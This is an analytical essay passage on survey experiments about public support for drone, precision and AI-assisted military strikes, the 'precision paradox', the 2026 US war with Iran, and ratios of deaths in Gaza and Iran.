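The political scientist James Igoe Walsh gave 1,248 Americans a fictional news story about a planned attack on terrorist training camps in Yemen. In the basic version, a drone strike would probably succeed without killing any American soldiers or any civilians. The other three versions described a raid with about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians.

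Each drawback lowered support, with the prospect of failure lowering it least and civilian deaths most. The result supports the critics' view that people back an attack more readily when their own soldiers are safe, but also suggests that expected civilian deaths can reduce that support. Walsh recruited the respondents over the internet, so they do not represent the whole public.

*Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh 2015) reports the same order of effects. *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Johns and Davies 2019) points out that the comparison between soldiers and civilians is rough, because respondents saw an estimated number only for the soldiers. Walsh's second experiment described attacks with identical results but varied the weapon, and people who read about precision weapons tolerated civilian harm less than those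 who read about other weapons. In terms of the earlier model, each civilian death did more political damage when the weapon had a reputation for accuracy, which would limit the rebound.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, use a standard bargaining model to explain why reducing the losses from using force might lead to war. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each expects to gain 30 from fighting (50 minus 20), so each will accept any peaceful division that gives it at least 30. If drones cut one country's losses to 5, it will accept no less than 45. The range of divisions that both countries will accept shrinks from 40 points to 25.

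When the range of acceptable deals is smaller, the two sides are more likely to fail to reach one, for example because one misjudges the other's strength. But acceptable deals still exist, so the country with drones might get better terms without a war.

Walsh and Schulzke found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to sending ground troops. They also recall that when the American pilot Scott O'Grady lost his plane over Bosnia in 1995 and evaded capture for six days, his escape became major news. The loss of a Predator drone there later that summer attracted much less attention.

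Later work casts doubt on how much of the effect comes from the drones themselves. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for ground troops, so mentioning a drone may also change what people assume about the conflict. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) prevented this inference by telling respondents that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Across three experiments, respondents then supported drone attacks no more than attacks by ground troops. People may still object to losing soldiers, as Walsh's first survey suggests, but they do not seem to favour an attack merely because it uses a drone.

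### Experts and the risk of escalation

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 experiment by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS put three questions about a territorial dispute to 259 members of the American public, 263 people in India and 656 people interested in security policy. Nearly half of the last group had served in the military. Half of each group read about drones and the other half about piloted aircraft.

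About 52 percent of the American public would send drones into the disputed area at a 50 percent risk of losing them. Support was lower for piloted aircraft, though it is unclear by how much. CNAS writes that support "dropped by 10 percent", but then calls a 27-point gap on the next question "much smaller". The difference was smaller among the security experts, but still statistically significant.

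The answers to the other two questions show why drones might not lead to more wars. Seventy-two percent of the American public would shoot down an intruding drone, and 45 percent would shoot down an intruding piloted aircraft. After losing a piloted aircraft, 64 percent would shoot down the enemy's next aircraft, but only 23 percent would do so after losing a drone. Drones could therefore cause more incidents while making each less likely to grow into a war. CNAS notes that Syria, Pakistan and Turkey each shot down a foreign drone in 2015 and that none of these incidents escalated.

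This reassurance applies to disputes in which both sides can shoot down aircraft and the losses are drones. It has little bearing on a campaign like the one in Gaza, where strikes kill people on the ground.

### Surveys about AI weapons

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. In every country, lethal force without human control was the least popular use. AI-assisted target selection falls outside that category because a person approves each strike, even if that person spends only 20 seconds on the decision.

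People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may regard it as a strategic necessity. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll that fits this explanation. In the poll, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was working on them.

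AI may also change whom people blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that when a drone had more autonomy, Americans blamed its operator less for a mistake that killed civilians. If voters also blamed political leaders less, such mistakes would do those leaders less political damage. But voters might equally blame leaders more for trusting the machine.

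Many of these experiments use terrorist targets, which might inflate support for an attack. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

### What imaginary attacks can and cannot show

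Because researchers assign the stories at random, they can test whether a detail such as civilian deaths changes people's answers. But they tell respondents in advance how many people will die, which a government rarely does. Johns and Davies ran four experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain, and higher civilian death tolls lowered support every time. Real events have had less consistent effects. In one poll, 92 percent of Americans had heard about the deadly bombing of the Amiriyah shelter in 1991, yet support for the Gulf War did not fall. Support for the Iraq war did fall after reports of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison.

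Newspaper coverage of the Iraq war may help explain this. Johns and Davies found that two leading American newspapers mentioned civilian deaths somewhat less often than military ones, described them in less detail, and often left out the number. A respondent who reads that a strike will kill civilians has clearer information than most voters get.

A weapon's reputation can also affect public support for a strike, apart from the number of deaths. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties. Casualties mattered most, but people often preferred a deadlier strike with a weapon they found acceptable, such as a conventional bomb, to a less deadly chemical or nuclear one. A reputation for precision might likewise win a weapon more support than its results justify, although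 the experiment did not include drones or AI.

These surveys matter only if leaders, who order the strikes, pay attention to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force and polling data changed politicians' views. Neither finding shows that leaders start more wars when they have precise weapons.

The history of American drone strikes in Pakistan is more direct evidence, and it supports the view that rules affect how often a weapon is used. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the strikes began in 2004 but did not exceed four a year before 2008. Early that year, officials stopped requiring crews to identify a named militant leader and let them attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants. Strikes rose to about 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010. A weapon that was cheap and safe for its crews was not enough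 to produce many strikes, but it did make them possible in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States was not officially at war and sending troops would have been much riskier.

AI could also advise leaders on whether to fight. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues that software can compare numbers of tanks and aircraft but not morale, will or luck, and may therefore make leaders too confident of victory. Renic compares this with Vietnam, where American officials relied on statistics and underestimated their enemy's determination. Renic does not test this argument, and admits that human leaders have often misjudged wars without software.

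### Whether precise force ends wars quickly

Supporters of precise weapons answer the charge that these weapons cause wars by arguing that they also end wars sooner. After the Gulf War, the American air force colonel John Warden argued that accurate attacks on an enemy's leaders and command posts could paralyse it before the armies had to fight.

Amos Fox, a military writer and doctoral researcher at the University of Reading, uses the term "precision paradox" for the way precise strikes can lead to more destruction. When a strike hits its target but fails to achieve its purpose, the attacker strikes again or sends in ground troops, and the repeated attacks kill more civilians and destroy more buildings. Fox thinks wars fought this way become long and destructive.

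In spring 2003, American aircrews tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders. The bombs often landed where the crews aimed them, but they killed none of the leaders and more than 100 bystanders. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings. Those who survived a strike moved to another building, which the coalition then bombed too. The battle lasted nearly ten months and destroyed more than 40,000 homes.

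Fox shows that planners can expect too much of a single accurate strike, but not that guided weapons make a war more destructive than unguided ones would. If each strike has the same chance *s* of achieving its purpose, the attacker needs an average of 1/*s* strikes per target. The harm per target is then:

harm per target = harm per strike ÷ *s*

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Guided | Unguided |
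|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed per strike | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of achieving the purpose | 40% | 20% |
| Strikes needed per target | 2.5 | 5 |
| Civilians killed per target | 2.5 | 15 |

A planner who expected one guided strike to be enough would underestimate deaths by a factor of 2.5, though the guided bombs would still kill only a sixth as many people as unguided ones. Fox acknowledges that nobody can refight Mosul with unguided bombs to make the real comparison.

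Fox also claims that precise strikes have never brought a war to a timely end. Kosovo is a difficult case for this claim, since Yugoslav forces withdrew after 78 days of bombing without a NATO invasion. But most of the bombs were unguided, so the case does not prove that precision ended the war.

### Iran after the ceasefire

The Iranian state survived the killing of its supreme leader and the bombing that ended with the ceasefire of 8 April 2026. On 15 June, just over 15 weeks after the first strikes, President Trump announced a preliminary peace deal, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). Two weeks later, D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*, reported American attacks on the Iranian coast and another agreement to halt attacks.

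Global News' *U.S. strikes Iran over troop deaths as campaign against Tehran continues* reported that the deal had collapsed by July. On 3 December, 40 weeks after the war began, there was still no lasting peace. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that an American blockade had turned back 163 ships and that Iran claimed mines had damaged several tankers.

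The official casualty count roughly shows how the fighting continued. *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran* (Turse, 2026) compares how many Americans were killed or wounded before and after 7 July, when the administration announced the end of the campaign, which it called Operation Epic Fury.

| | 28 February to 6 July | 7 July to 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 18 | 12 |
| Americans killed or wounded | 436 | 444 |
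| Average per week | 24 | 37 |

The weekly averages make the later fighting look more intense than it probably was, because the earlier average covers 18 weeks, including three months after the April ceasefire. If nearly all the earlier casualties came from the first five and a half weeks of heavy bombing, the rate during the bombing was close to 80 a week, about twice the rate in the later fighting, which went on for longer.

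Official dates and counts have also shifted. *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict "Operation Epic Fury"* (LaPorta) reports that the Pentagon later said the operation had ended on 5 May. Going by that date, at least as many casualties came after the declared end. *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death — Six Months Late* (Turse, 2026) reports that the military took until October to acknowledge Major Sorffly Davius's death in March.

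The war is strong evidence against the idea that precise attacks on leaders and bases bring a quick victory. It fits Fox's prediction of a long war better than it fits his explanation. By July American commanders had reportedly run through most of their target list, so targets that survived accurate strikes do not seem to have been the main problem. But Iran could still attack ships and American bases, and the bombing had not settled the dispute.

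It is harder to say whether cheap force prolonged the war. By May the fighting had cost the American military about $29 billion, not counting repairs to more than a dozen damaged bases. If leaders expected a cheap war, they were wrong, but that expectation would better explain why they started the war than why it continued. The blockade fits the critics' argument better. In December Trump praised it for putting pressure on Iran "without even using major force", which suggests he felt little urgency to end it. This resembles Moyn's claim that war lasts longer when it seems less brutal, though a ground invasion might have lasted even longer.

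### Deaths on each side

In both Gaza and Iran, the weaker side suffered nearly all the deaths. The Israeli figure for Gaza covers only the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The lower Iranian figure and the figure for deaths on the other side come from The Straits Times. The higher Iranian figure is a count up to 8 April by the human rights group Hengaw.

| War | Deaths on the stronger side | Deaths on the weaker side | Ratio |
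|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, October 2023 to December 2026 | about 1,200 | 74,812 | 1 to 62 |
| Iran, February to June 2026 | 39 (26 Israelis, 13 Americans) | 3,000 to 7,650 | 1 to 77, up to 1 to 196 |

Israel also lost soldiers after 7 October, but even another 1,000 Israeli deaths would leave a ratio of 1 to 34. The table leaves out deaths in other countries. About 3,700 people died in Lebanon after Israel renewed its attacks there, and strikes, mainly by Iran, killed people across the Middle East, including South Asian workers in the Gulf.

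Superior force of any kind can make one side's losses much smaller than the other's. NATO lost nobody in combat over Kosovo in 1999, 18 years before Project Maven began, and most of the bombs it dropped were unguided. An air force that can destroy its enemy's defences will usually lose far fewer people than its enemy, however it finds its targets.

Safety from retaliation widens the gap in losses by reducing deaths on the stronger side. Sometimes an attacker gains that safety by putting civilians at greater risk. In Raqqa, the United States sent few ground troops and relied on local allies and air strikes. Fox quotes the research organisation RAND, which concluded that this "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population". Fox also cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who warned that an enemy without precise weapons may respond by breaking the laws of war.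 Islamic State did so in Raqqa, further endangering residents by using them as human shields.

The war on Iran put Americans at risk, unlike the riskless warfare that troubled Kahn. Turse reports that American air force personnel received more than 1,200 warnings of imminent attack in 38 days. Hundreds of Americans suffered injuries, but few died, probably because of air defences, shelters and early warning. The weaker side can therefore suffer far more deaths even when it hits back often.

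The gap in losses seems to narrow when both sides can reach each other's cities. About six civilians died in Ukraine for every person killed inside Russia in October 2026, according to UN and Russian counts. These are mostly civilian deaths from a single month, so they are only loosely comparable with the figures for Gaza and Iran. Russia's readiness to attack civilians also affects the ratio.

Faster target selection can widen the gap in deaths between the two sides by killing more people on the weaker side. By a rough upper estimate, AI accounted for half of Israel's strikes in Gaza in the first five weeks. If it also accounted for half of all deaths in the war, the ratio of deaths between the two sides would still have been about 1 to 31 without it. On that generous assumption, AI would have doubled a gap that was already very large. There is no comparable estimate for Iran.

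The weaker side can also make a war expensive in a way that death counts don't measure. Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil. By mid-June Americans had paid about $60 billion more for fuel than they would have at earlier prices, or $460 per household. The Straits Times writes that Trump was under pressure at home and abroad when he announced the June deal. Higher fuel prices may have restrained American leaders more than the deaths of 13 soldiers did, but they also hurt people in countries that had no part in the war.

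### Whether a one-sided war kills fewer people

A defender of precise force can accept these ratios and still argue that an even war might have killed more people in total. Iran's war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, in which neither side could win decisively, killed hundreds of thousands. Suppose an even war would kill 5,000 people on each side, while a one-sided war would kill 40 on one side and 4,000 on the other. The one-sided war is far less equal but kills about 6,000 fewer people.

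As with a single strike, the effect on deaths depends on what the stronger country would have done without its advantage. If it would have fought anyway, the advantage saves lives on both sides, but if it would have stayed at peace, the one-sided war adds 4,040 deaths. With these numbers, the advantage lowers expected deaths only if the chance of an even war without it was more than about 40 percent. A stronger country may also fight several one-sided wars in the time it would take to recover from an even one.

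This reply is more persuasive for Gaza than for Iran. After the 7 October attack, Israel would almost certainly have gone to war with whatever weapons it had, and a slower ground campaign with more artillery might also have killed a great many people. The United States had been hostile to Iran for more than four decades without invading it. The most likely alternative to the air war was probably more years of sanctions, threats and occasional strikes.
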